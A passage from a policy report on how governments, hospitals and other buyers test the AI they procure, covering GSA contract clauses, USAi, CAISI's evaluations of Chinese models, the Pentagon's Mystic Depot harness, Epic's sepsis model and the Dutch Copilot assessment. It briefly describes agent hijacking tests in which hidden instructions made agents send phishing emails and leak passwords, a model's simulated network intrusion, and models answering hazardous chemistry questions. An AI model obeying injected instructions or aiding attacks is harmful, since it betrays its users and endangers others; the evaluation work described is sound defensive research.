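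Testing could settle part of this disagreement. If the dispute is about whether a model can identify targets reliably, the department could run trials and show the company the results. Testing can't settle whether the government should assemble detailed profiles of its citizens, because the objection would be stronger if a model did this perfectly.

Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court. In March 2026 a federal judge in California provisionally blocked them. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the company's case.

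GSA's June revision backed away from a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports. It also added a requirement that the government give a contractor written notice and a chance to correct a problem before ending its contract for cause. The final clause still overrides a seller's conflicting terms of service, including any usage limits that conflict with it.

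The episode shows a problem with relying on buyers to protect against large-scale harm. A developer's refusals and usage policies protect people outside the transaction, but a customer may see them as defects. Here the customer tried to have them removed and was large enough to have a real chance of succeeding.

### The Defense Department's contract guidance

In October 2026 the Defense Department issued guidance on applying the "unbiased AI" principles to its purchases. MeriTalk reports that the guidance includes standard wording for tenders and contracts and an attachment on choosing which documents to request. Purchases must comply with the executive order and M-26-04, but officials may adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase.

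The department enforces the principles mainly through a complaint procedure. If a model's output appears to break them, the department sends the contractor a written notice, and the contractor has 15 business days to respond. The department treats the compliance terms as material parts of the contract, so a contractor that fails to take required corrective action has breached it. The complaint procedure relies on somebody noticing a bad answer, whereas GSA can use automated assessments to look for one before it affects anybody.

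Officials may also ask for acceptable use policies and for information about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards. For a sensitive use, that could include a developer's results on dangerous capabilities, but only as background to the two principles the guidance implements, which concern truth and neutrality. Those concerns are narrow for a department whose suppliers' models might help with cyberattacks or weapons design, though a purchasing rule on LLM neutrality would not be the natural place to address those risks. The department's own technical tests may cover more.

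### European and British rules

The European Union instead has voluntary model clauses that public bodies can copy into their contracts. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025. It has one version for systems that the EU's AI Act defines as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or to decide on public benefits, and a lighter version for other systems.

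In the high-risk version, the supplier does most of the testing, to the buyer's specification. Before delivery, it tests the system and documents how accurate and robust the system is for its intended purpose. The public body may audit the supplier's compliance. By contrast, the American clause requires only reasonable efforts from the seller on the quality of answers and reserves the detailed testing for the government.

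The European clauses also define risk more broadly, as risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. A city that bought a system to allocate school places would want to know whether it treated children from different neighbourhoods fairly, and could use the clauses to have the supplier explain an individual decision. Under GSA's clause, an American city could test for bias, but the explanation would be only a summary of the steps the system recorded.

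Neither version of the European clauses requires a dangerous-capability test. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This duty applies whether or not a public body buys the model, and the developer pays for the evaluation.

The UK government advises departments on buying AI but largely leaves the contract terms to them. Its *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) recommend assessing a system's risks before buying it, avoiding "black box" algorithms and vendor lock-in, and planning for the system's whole life. They also recommend considering bidders' answers about technical and ethical limitations when comparing offers. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) advises officials to involve commercial colleagues from the start. A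 department could follow this advice and sign a contract with anything from no testing rights to rights as strong as GSA's.

The British guidelines don't mention dangerous capabilities either. They were written before the current generation of chatbots, when public bodies were more likely to buy systems that sorted applications or predicted demand. The AI Security Institute is responsible for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

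## Government testing of the models it buys

GSA's clause gives the government the right to test a contractor's model, but someone still has to write, run and pay for the tests. GSA runs a shared platform where civilian agencies compare models. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have asked industry to build them a test system. A small group of evaluators in the Commerce Department supplies testing methods and tests some models.

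### Comparing models on USAi

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 so federal employees could try several companies' models before their agency bought one. It opened with models from four developers, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, and left out Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said a month later that agencies could compare models directly. FedScoop reported that GSA was also recording how the models behaved, including signs of bias, and showing agencies the scores.

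A benefits agency could have two models draft replies to 50 letters from claimants, then ask caseworkers to grade the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. This would cost little beyond staff time and would show how the models handle the agency's own work. But it covers only the models themselves, so the agency would have to test any finished assistant separately.

At first GSA paid for the platform. Its fiscal 2027 budget documents, quoted in GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026), listed 15 pilot agencies and a substantial waiting list. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. The budget documents also announced that free access would end. *USAi is no longer free for federal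 agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of each agency's usage in September, but GSA gave Will no details of the price.

The fee could cause the problem that broke up the pool of 40 companies. If running the platform cost $5 million a year, apart from usage, 25 agencies splitting it equally would each pay $200,000. If ten of them left, the other 15 would each pay about $333,000, and some of those might leave too. GSA seems aware of the risk. Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, said in May that GSA was asking agencies what return they saw from the platform and working out how large a team it would need, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi* (2026).

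Agencies get more than test results for the USAi fee, which gives it an advantage over a pool that only buys test reports. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, told a webinar in October that GSA handles acquisition and testing so that agencies can start using the models quickly. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, he says this saves them months. An agency that stayed out might learn from a colleague which model scored best, but it would still have to do its own security approvals and buying.

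GSA also wants agencies to use AI, and now needs fees from those that do. It would lose a customer if its scores persuaded an agency to buy nothing. There is no sign that GSA has softened any score, and the usage charges only pass on what the models cost. But the platform's staff, like a claims director with a contract to defend, have more of a stake in the results than an internal auditor would.

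Temporary discounts may also have made careful testing seem less urgent. GSA had negotiated discounts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that were due to expire at the end of September 2026, and it was trying to extend some of them. An agency about to pay full price has more reason to check whether a cheaper model would do, although by then its staff may be used to the one they have.

### Borrowing the government's evaluators

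In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to improve the testing on USAi. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. CAISI was originally called the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

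Under the agreement, CAISI provides tools and advice, and GSA and the agencies do the testing. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes planned guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards. GSA says CAISI will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. For example, CAISI could help the benefits agency learn that a model's score on graduate science questions poorly predicts how well it answers claimants, and then help the agency build a better test.

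The agreement covers performance, security and functionality in users' everyday work, so its scope is close to M-25-22's. CAISI also tests models for dangerous capabilities, but neither agency listed those tests as part of its work for USAi.

The announcements don't mention any payment from GSA to CAISI. CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If dozens of agencies asked for help with their own workflows, CAISI could not give each of them much on that budget, which may be why GSA and CAISI plan checklists that agencies can use themselves.

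### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed public results are for models that USAi did not offer at its launch. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. These evaluations show how the evaluators advising GSA work, although they aren't acquisition tests. They also allow a rare comparison between a seller's results and a government's.

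CAISI's first report, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material an agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent obey it instead of the user. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

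In April 2026 CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it was near GPT-5 in capability, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science, public questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
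| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics, public questions | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming, public tasks | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Programming, unpublished tasks | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning, restricted tasks | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 scored five points below Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench, a public programming benchmark, and 16 points below it on PortBench, a programming benchmark that CAISI wrote and kept private. The gap may be wider on PortBench because DeepSeek V4's training data included some of the SWE-Bench tasks or similar ones. The benchmarks may also test different skills, since PortBench requires rewriting a whole program in another language, while SWE-Bench requires repairing an existing one.

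CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

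DeepSeek could have reported every figure honestly and still given a flattering picture of its model. CAISI reproduced its GPQA-Diamond score, partly to check that the model was running properly. The difference came from the choice of tests, because DeepSeek selected the benchmarks in its own report, whereas CAISI committed to its main set before seeing the results. This is similar to ratings shopping, except that the seller chose the tests rather than the evaluator.

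The Chinese developer Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, against 61 per cent for Opus 4.8. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and, for the mathematics tests, Z.ai's own prompt, without which the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

But CAISI also had an interest in the results. When it published the first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening while an independent index shows it holding fairly steady. Committing to benchmarks in advance prevents a tester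 from dropping inconvenient results, but the tester can still choose benchmarks on which it expects one side to do well.

Some of the results CAISI published were inconvenient for its own department. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. None of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, though an automated search for new attacks succeeded against it sooner than against American models. A buyer choosing on price or on resistance to publicly available attacks could cite either finding as a reason not to choose an American supplier.

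CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the model's weights and running them on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service, and it warned that tests of the service might give different results. It tested American models in two configurations. To measure capability, it switched off the developers' system-level safeguards, which are filters around the model. To measure security, it left them on, as ordinary customers would have them. An agency comparing products needs results with the safeguards on, while one assessing how dangerous a model could be needs results with them off.

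The reports also cover ideological content, which federal purchasing rules treat as a risk in American products. CAISI measured how often Chinese models agreed with Chinese Communist Party positions. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, agreed about 26 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese and 7 per cent when asked in English, so a buyer who tested only in English would have missed most of the agreement.

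### The state as security authority

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, sets up testing to protect the public rather than to guide purchases, like the testing done by Britain's AI Security Institute. TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* (2026) describes a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop the process with NIST and other offices. A model that crosses a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

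Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government to assess a model still in development, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government must protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property.

Testing under the order differs from testing on USAi because the government has a different purpose. On USAi, an agency tries a model to see whether it does the agency's work well, and picks another if it doesn't. Under the order, evaluators want to know what the model could help an attacker do. The government can't remove that danger by not buying the model, because an attacker could use somebody else's subscription. The government therefore needs access before release, and the developer decides whether to give it.

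CAISI already had that kind of access through voluntary agreements. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new versions in May 2026. These cover testing before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards or none. This is much more access than GSA's clause gives the government as a customer.

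In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newer model, on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once somebody gave it access to the network. The evaluators also point out that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

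That result would not help a benefits agency choose a model to answer letters, but the agency might still care about it because its own network could be a target.

As with the Gujarat audits, the value of a test depends on who is willing to use it. CAISI had apparently tested the model involved a few days before the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Its findings seem to have had little influence, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which traces the decision to a contest among people close to the president.

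The order may indirectly affect ordinary purchases. TechTarget expects company buyers to ask suppliers whether they take part, but advises them not to expect a supplier to disclose the classified benchmark. A bank could therefore learn that a developer had submitted a model, but not what the evaluators found.

### A test harness for the Pentagon

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies want something closer to acquisition testing. On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a request for proposals called Mystic Depot. They asked for a harness (software that connects to a model, gives it tasks, scores the answers and reports the results) and a way of writing benchmarks for the government's own work. Companies had until 24 March to reply.

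Testers normally have to connect each new product to the tests by hand. With a shared harness, the government could run the same tasks on any supplier's system and repeat them when a new version comes out. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that officials want the harness to run on unclassified networks, classified clouds and computers with no outside connection. They also want it to simulate a failing network, because a model that works well in an office may be useless where communications keep dropping out.

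To build the benchmarks, a supplier would have to identify the abilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks, write realistic scenarios and define a good score. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the supplier should also use open models to set a baseline and make the tests hard to game. A hypothetical mission might be sorting 200 intercepted messages by urgency. The test harness would record how many urgent messages an analyst finds alone, the model finds alone, and the two find together.

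The comparison with people is the best part of the plan. Suppose the model finds 90 per cent of the urgent messages and the analyst finds 85. Those scores favour buying the model, but they don't show how well the two work together. If the analyst trusts the model too much and stops looking, the two together may do no better than the model alone, and the agency is paying for a second check it doesn't get. Peck, writing for Military Times, quotes the Defense Innovation Unit's requirement to find out whether the team does better than either alone.

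The harness must also attack the systems automatically with hostile prompts. Like CAISI's hijacking tests, these attacks show whether an enemy could turn the buyer's own system against it. The published descriptions don't mention testing whether the same model would help an enemy write malware, though a national-security customer has more reason than most to want to know.

Outside experts agree that the department needs something like this. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* calls the lack of proper evaluation the core problem in the department's rapid adoption of AI, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says the department has no standard safety benchmarks it can enforce. Meanwhile, in early May, about six weeks after the deadline for Mystic Depot proposals, the department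 announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks, according to GovWin IQ.

### The Pentagon's independent tester

The Defense Department already has an office meant to prevent this kind of rush. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after complaints that the armed services were evaluating their own weapons. In operational testing, ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions, rather than engineers trying it on a test range.

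The law protects the office's independence. The president appoints the director, the Senate confirms the appointment, and the director reports to the secretary of defense without going through the officials who buy weapons. The director also reports to Congress. Before a major weapon goes into full production, the law requires the director to report to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and the weapon works in combat. The department can still go ahead after a bad report.

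DOT&E sponsored research at Virginia Tech on an AI test harness for the department. The resulting paper, *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024), came out 18 months before the Mystic Depot request.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He called the work he was cutting redundant and not required by law, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The order left the director's legal powers unchanged, but with half the staff the director can watch fewer tests and question fewer test plans, and a weapon that the office has not watched closely is unlikely to get a critical report.

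The stated reason was efficiency, and there is no proof that Hegseth wanted fewer bad reports, but his position gave him a motive. He is responsible for getting new systems to the troops, and DefenseScoop reports that by March 2026 he and the department's technology chief were pressing for faster use of AI. Unlike the insurer's claims director, who could choose his testing firm, the people who run a weapons programme are barred by law from choosing the director, but the law leaves the size of the director's staff largely to the secretary.

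The safeguard also fits AI poorly. The production rule was written for aircraft and missiles, which take years to build and have a clear decision point. A subscription chatbot keeps changing and may never reach one. Mystic Depot's continuous testing would suit AI better, but the request came from a unit whose purpose is to bring in commercial technology, and DOT&E was not one of the two offices that announced it.

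### Testers with other customers

Government testers often rely on outside firms, and at least one of these firms also works for developers. Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data and builds tests for AI models, became a partner of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2025. A developer could have Scale test its model with methods that Scale and the institute had designed together, then choose whether to share the results with the government, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. A developer could keep a poor result private, just as a bond issuer can hide a bad credit rating.

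The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and the government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

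The partnership was a cooperative research agreement, under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but can't pay its partner, so Scale presumably covered its own costs. Scale could still benefit from the work in other ways. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government wanted. Scale also supplies the Pentagon directly. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Thunderforge Project* (2025), a military planning system of that name uses Scale's AI agents and its expertise in testing.

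Scale's ties to developers go beyond ordinary sales. In June 2025 Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49 per cent of the company and hired its chief executive to lead Meta's AI work. If Scale ran a test that decided which model an agency bought, it might have to grade Meta's model against those of Meta's competitors, and it would know the secret questions. None of this suggests that Scale has done anything improper, and the government, not Scale, decides what to do with DualChem's results. But government funding for a test doesn't by itself make the tester independent of the companies it tests.

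Mystic Depot's requirements address part of the problem. Peck quotes a condition that the system give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", which covers how the harness treats the products. An agency would also want to know who else pays the firm that built the harness, and whether staff who write the classified questions later go to work for a developer.

### Results that have stayed private

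Government agencies have published very little about the models they buy.

| Testing | What it measures | Who pays | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAi | How well models do office work, and their biases | GSA, and since September 2026 the agencies that use it | None known |
| Mystic Depot | How well systems do military and intelligence work, alone and with people | Defense Department and intelligence agencies | None known |
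| CAISI's reports on Chinese models | Ability, cost, security and safeguards | Commerce Department | Several detailed reports from September 2025 to July 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Federal government | None known, and the threshold is secret |

When GSA and CAISI announced their agreement, GSA did not reply to a reporter's questions about how it currently tested models, what its scoring rubric would look like and whether it would publish the assessments, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Publishing the bias scores that Shive described would be especially useful, since critics worry about how officials will judge ideological content. No agency appears to have published a case in which a USAi comparison led it to reject a model or choose a cheaper one.

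CAISI has also kept most of its work private. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Its reports on Chinese models include American ones for comparison (Opus 4.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on PortBench, for example), but they contain no full assessment of an American product that agencies use.

CAISI then stopped publishing, though accounts differ about when. Transformer says the administration halted CAISI's assessment reports in June 2026, yet CAISI released the Kimi K3 findings in late July. Congress was asking about the halt by August, and in November the Associated Press reported that publication had stopped. Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear this will lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the technology industry, while others think closer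 ties to the president could bring it more money and influence.

Agencies have good reasons for some secrecy beyond protecting the questions. Describing exactly how a model broke into a simulated network, for example, could help somebody attack a real one. An agency could still publish the model's name and version, the number of questions, the overall score and whether it bought the model. If many agencies did this, researchers could compare government scores with the developers' own, as CAISI did for DeepSeek, and see whether the gap is larger when the government is the customer.

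## Tests that deploying organisations ran or commissioned

Federal agencies have published almost nothing about the performance of the AI they buy. Hospitals have published more, partly because some employ researchers whose careers depend on publishing.

### A sepsis alarm at Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

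The usual measure of a sepsis prediction model is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic tested its model at three sites and estimated an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

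In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 of the university's patients. The hospital already had the model's scores and records of which patients became septic, so the researchers didn't need Epic to show them how the model worked. *Identification and Validation of an Explainable Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that they measured an AUROC of 0.63. The model identified only 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

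Other hospitals got similar results on average. The meta-analysis of three outside studies, covering 922,754 patients, found an AUROC of 0.65. But *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results ranged from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. A hospital that rejected the model because of Michigan's result might have given up a tool that worked well on its own patients.

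Sellers' figures are sometimes closer to the results of outside studies. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 for another model, which predicts hospital readmissions. Five outside studies pooled in the same meta-analysis gave 0.70, although three of them had a serious risk of bias.

### What Epic and the hospitals did next

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in November 2022. Each hospital can train it on its own past patients, and it uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) says that the update addressed earlier criticisms of the model's method. One criticism was that the first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect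 an infection already, so the model was partly predicting what the staff knew.

The timing suggests that outside tests influenced Epic, but the company could also have improved a four-year-old model without them.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 visits to four American health systems, including Michigan's. Most of the researchers worked at institutions that used the model. Epic had told them in an online meeting that its own tests at three sites gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. The researchers measured 0.82 to 0.92, which supported Epic's claim. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

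| Health system | AUROC of second version | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The third column shows why a hospital can't rely on another hospital's test. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan has to flag patients who score at least 14 out of 100, while Emory's threshold is 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more than 40 per cent of its cases.

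Even at the right setting, false alarms remain common. Michigan's sample contained 32,642 visits over four months, of which 1,345 involved sepsis. At the rates in the study, a threshold of 14 would flag about 6,100 visits, including about 800 of the sepsis cases, and miss more than 500 others. Hospital managers need the number of flagged visits to decide how many nurses they can spare to answer alerts, and an AUROC doesn't show it.

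The results also depend on choices that even an honest tester has to make. The researchers left out patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. This removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. The second version's AUROC at Michigan was 0.82 when the researchers judged it once per visit and 0.72 when they judged every prediction over the whole stay. A seller and a buyer could each pick one of these figures and report it truthfully.

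Another problem is that the hospitals were acting on the alerts during the test. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relies partly on those orders, so a false alarm could be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier level at all four systems, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

According to Epic, by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The Michigan result had been public for four years. Changing to the new version takes work, including the local training that all four systems in Wong and colleagues' study did, and a small hospital may not have the staff for it.

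### How many hospitals test

Surveys cover more organisations than published studies do. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), from ASTP, the US health department's technology policy office, reports that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. HIT Consultant's *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains*, which covers the same research, reports that 82 per cent of hospitals had evaluated models for accuracy and 74 per cent for bias, though fewer had done so for all or most of their models.

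An earlier study, which analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey, found less testing. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. The two studies may have counted differently, so the figures of 61 and 82 per cent don't necessarily show a rise in a year. For example, a hospital that has tested one of its ten models counts as a tester under a loose definition but not under a strict one.

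The hospitals reported both sets of figures themselves. A "yes" could mean anything from a study like Michigan's to a committee reading the supplier's report, and the surveys don't include the test results.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. Hospitals that used the model supplied with their record software were less likely to test, so the hospitals that depend most on the seller's figures seem to be the least likely to check them. In 2024, 80 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI got some of it from the supplier of their record software.

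Money probably explains some of this, since a test needs staff who can extract and analyse the data. Hospitals that build their own models already have those staff and need a test to know whether the model works, while a hospital that buys a finished product can assume that somebody else has tested it.

### The Dutch government and Microsoft's Copilot

The Dutch government commissions tests before its departments adopt a product and uses the results to bargain with the seller. SLM Rijk, a unit of the Ministry of Justice, is the government's central negotiator with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, according to DataGuidance. SLM Rijk works with SURF, a cooperative that buys IT for Dutch schools, universities and research institutes.

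Their assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot was a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which European law requires before an organisation uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Copilot is an assistant that summarises and drafts text inside Microsoft's office programs and can draw on the user's emails and documents. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo of 18 December 2024, announced the result to government IT officials.

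The assessors found four high risks. One was that Microsoft kept some usage data for an unknown period, so someone might later identify the people it described. Another was that Copilot could produce text with false personal details, which could harm someone's finances or reputation if an official relied on it. Microsoft's contract with the government made it a "processor", a company that handles data only on its customer's instructions. Privacy-Web's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* reports that the assessors found Microsoft also processed data outside those instructions and wasn't open about it. The seller's claim that failed was a contractual promise, rather than an accuracy figure as in Michigan.

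SLM Rijk and the information security service for Dutch municipalities (IBD) advised public bodies not to use Copilot until Microsoft had dealt with the four risks. SURF gave its members similar advice.

IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025) warns that organisations often fail to restrict access to their documents properly, and that Copilot can then use files that the person asking shouldn't see. If a town hall kept staff sickness records in an unlocked folder, few employees would ever come across them, but Copilot might quote them in answer to an innocent question about a colleague. Microsoft couldn't fix the folder's permissions, and wouldn't find the problem by testing Copilot at its own offices.

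In the negotiations that followed, Microsoft promised in a letter to the Dutch government to explain by 4 April 2025 how it applied its privacy principles when developing AI, and to work out with SLM Rijk how much detail to give. It also proposed regular meetings until then. The promised explanation fell short of the government's request for specific data on how accurate Copilot was about people.

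By September 2025, Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy, had repeated the assessment for SURF. Its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) found two medium and nine low risks, and no remaining high ones. It covered only the paid education licences. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025) reports that SURF downgraded two of the original four risks to medium after long negotiations. In May 2026 SLM Rijk and SURF reassessed the product again. Kimmijser, a Microsoft employee, says in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that they confirmed public bodies could use it responsibly. Microsoft has an interest in presenting the outcome as approval.

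The government had used this method before with Microsoft, agreeing an improvement plan before it published an earlier assessment of the company's office software. Microsoft then made the most urgent changes, and SLM Rijk tested them in June 2019 and found them satisfactory. The two sides had also negotiated control rights for the government that spring, according to Privacy-Web's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft*.

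This arrangement avoids much of the trouble that stopped 40 buyers from paying for one test. SLM Rijk negotiates for the whole central government, which gains enough from an assessment to justify the cost even if others read it for free. Companies and foreign governments could also read a public version of the Copilot assessment. Microsoft had a reason to respond because the Dutch could tell a large group of customers not to buy. A repeat assessment could then check whether it had responded.

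The weak point is that the ministry and SURF wanted a product their members could use. They judged Microsoft's improvements themselves, and the consultancy depended on a client with that interest for its next assignment. There is no sign that this softened the results, and the consultancy refused to clear the product completely. But anyone relying on the improved rating should also read the list of remaining risks.

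### Singapore's pairs of testers and deployers

Singapore's trial of finished applications is the closest thing to a market for tests that customers commission. It began in February 2025, and the organisers published the results at the end of May. According to the AI Verify Foundation, participants came from ten industries and nine countries or territories.

Human experts were needed at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. Speaking about the results, Mr Shameek said the technology wasn't yet good enough to trust blindly. If a test needs experienced claims staff to judge hundreds of answers, the insurer can't make it cheap by buying better software.

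The testing guidelines that followed cover four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to deliberate attack. A deployer can test its own product for all four without the model developer's help.

It is unclear who paid the testers. A company that joins a government scheme and has a tester found for it hasn't shown that it would search for one itself and pay the full price. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* says the government's purposes included helping the market for outside testing to grow. Such help would hardly have been necessary if customers had already been buying enough tests.

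A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, replaced the trial on 7 July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists the growth of a viable assurance market among the programme's aims. The sandbox will be better evidence of demand than the trial if deployers keep hiring their testers after leaving the sandbox.

### Banks that share one audit

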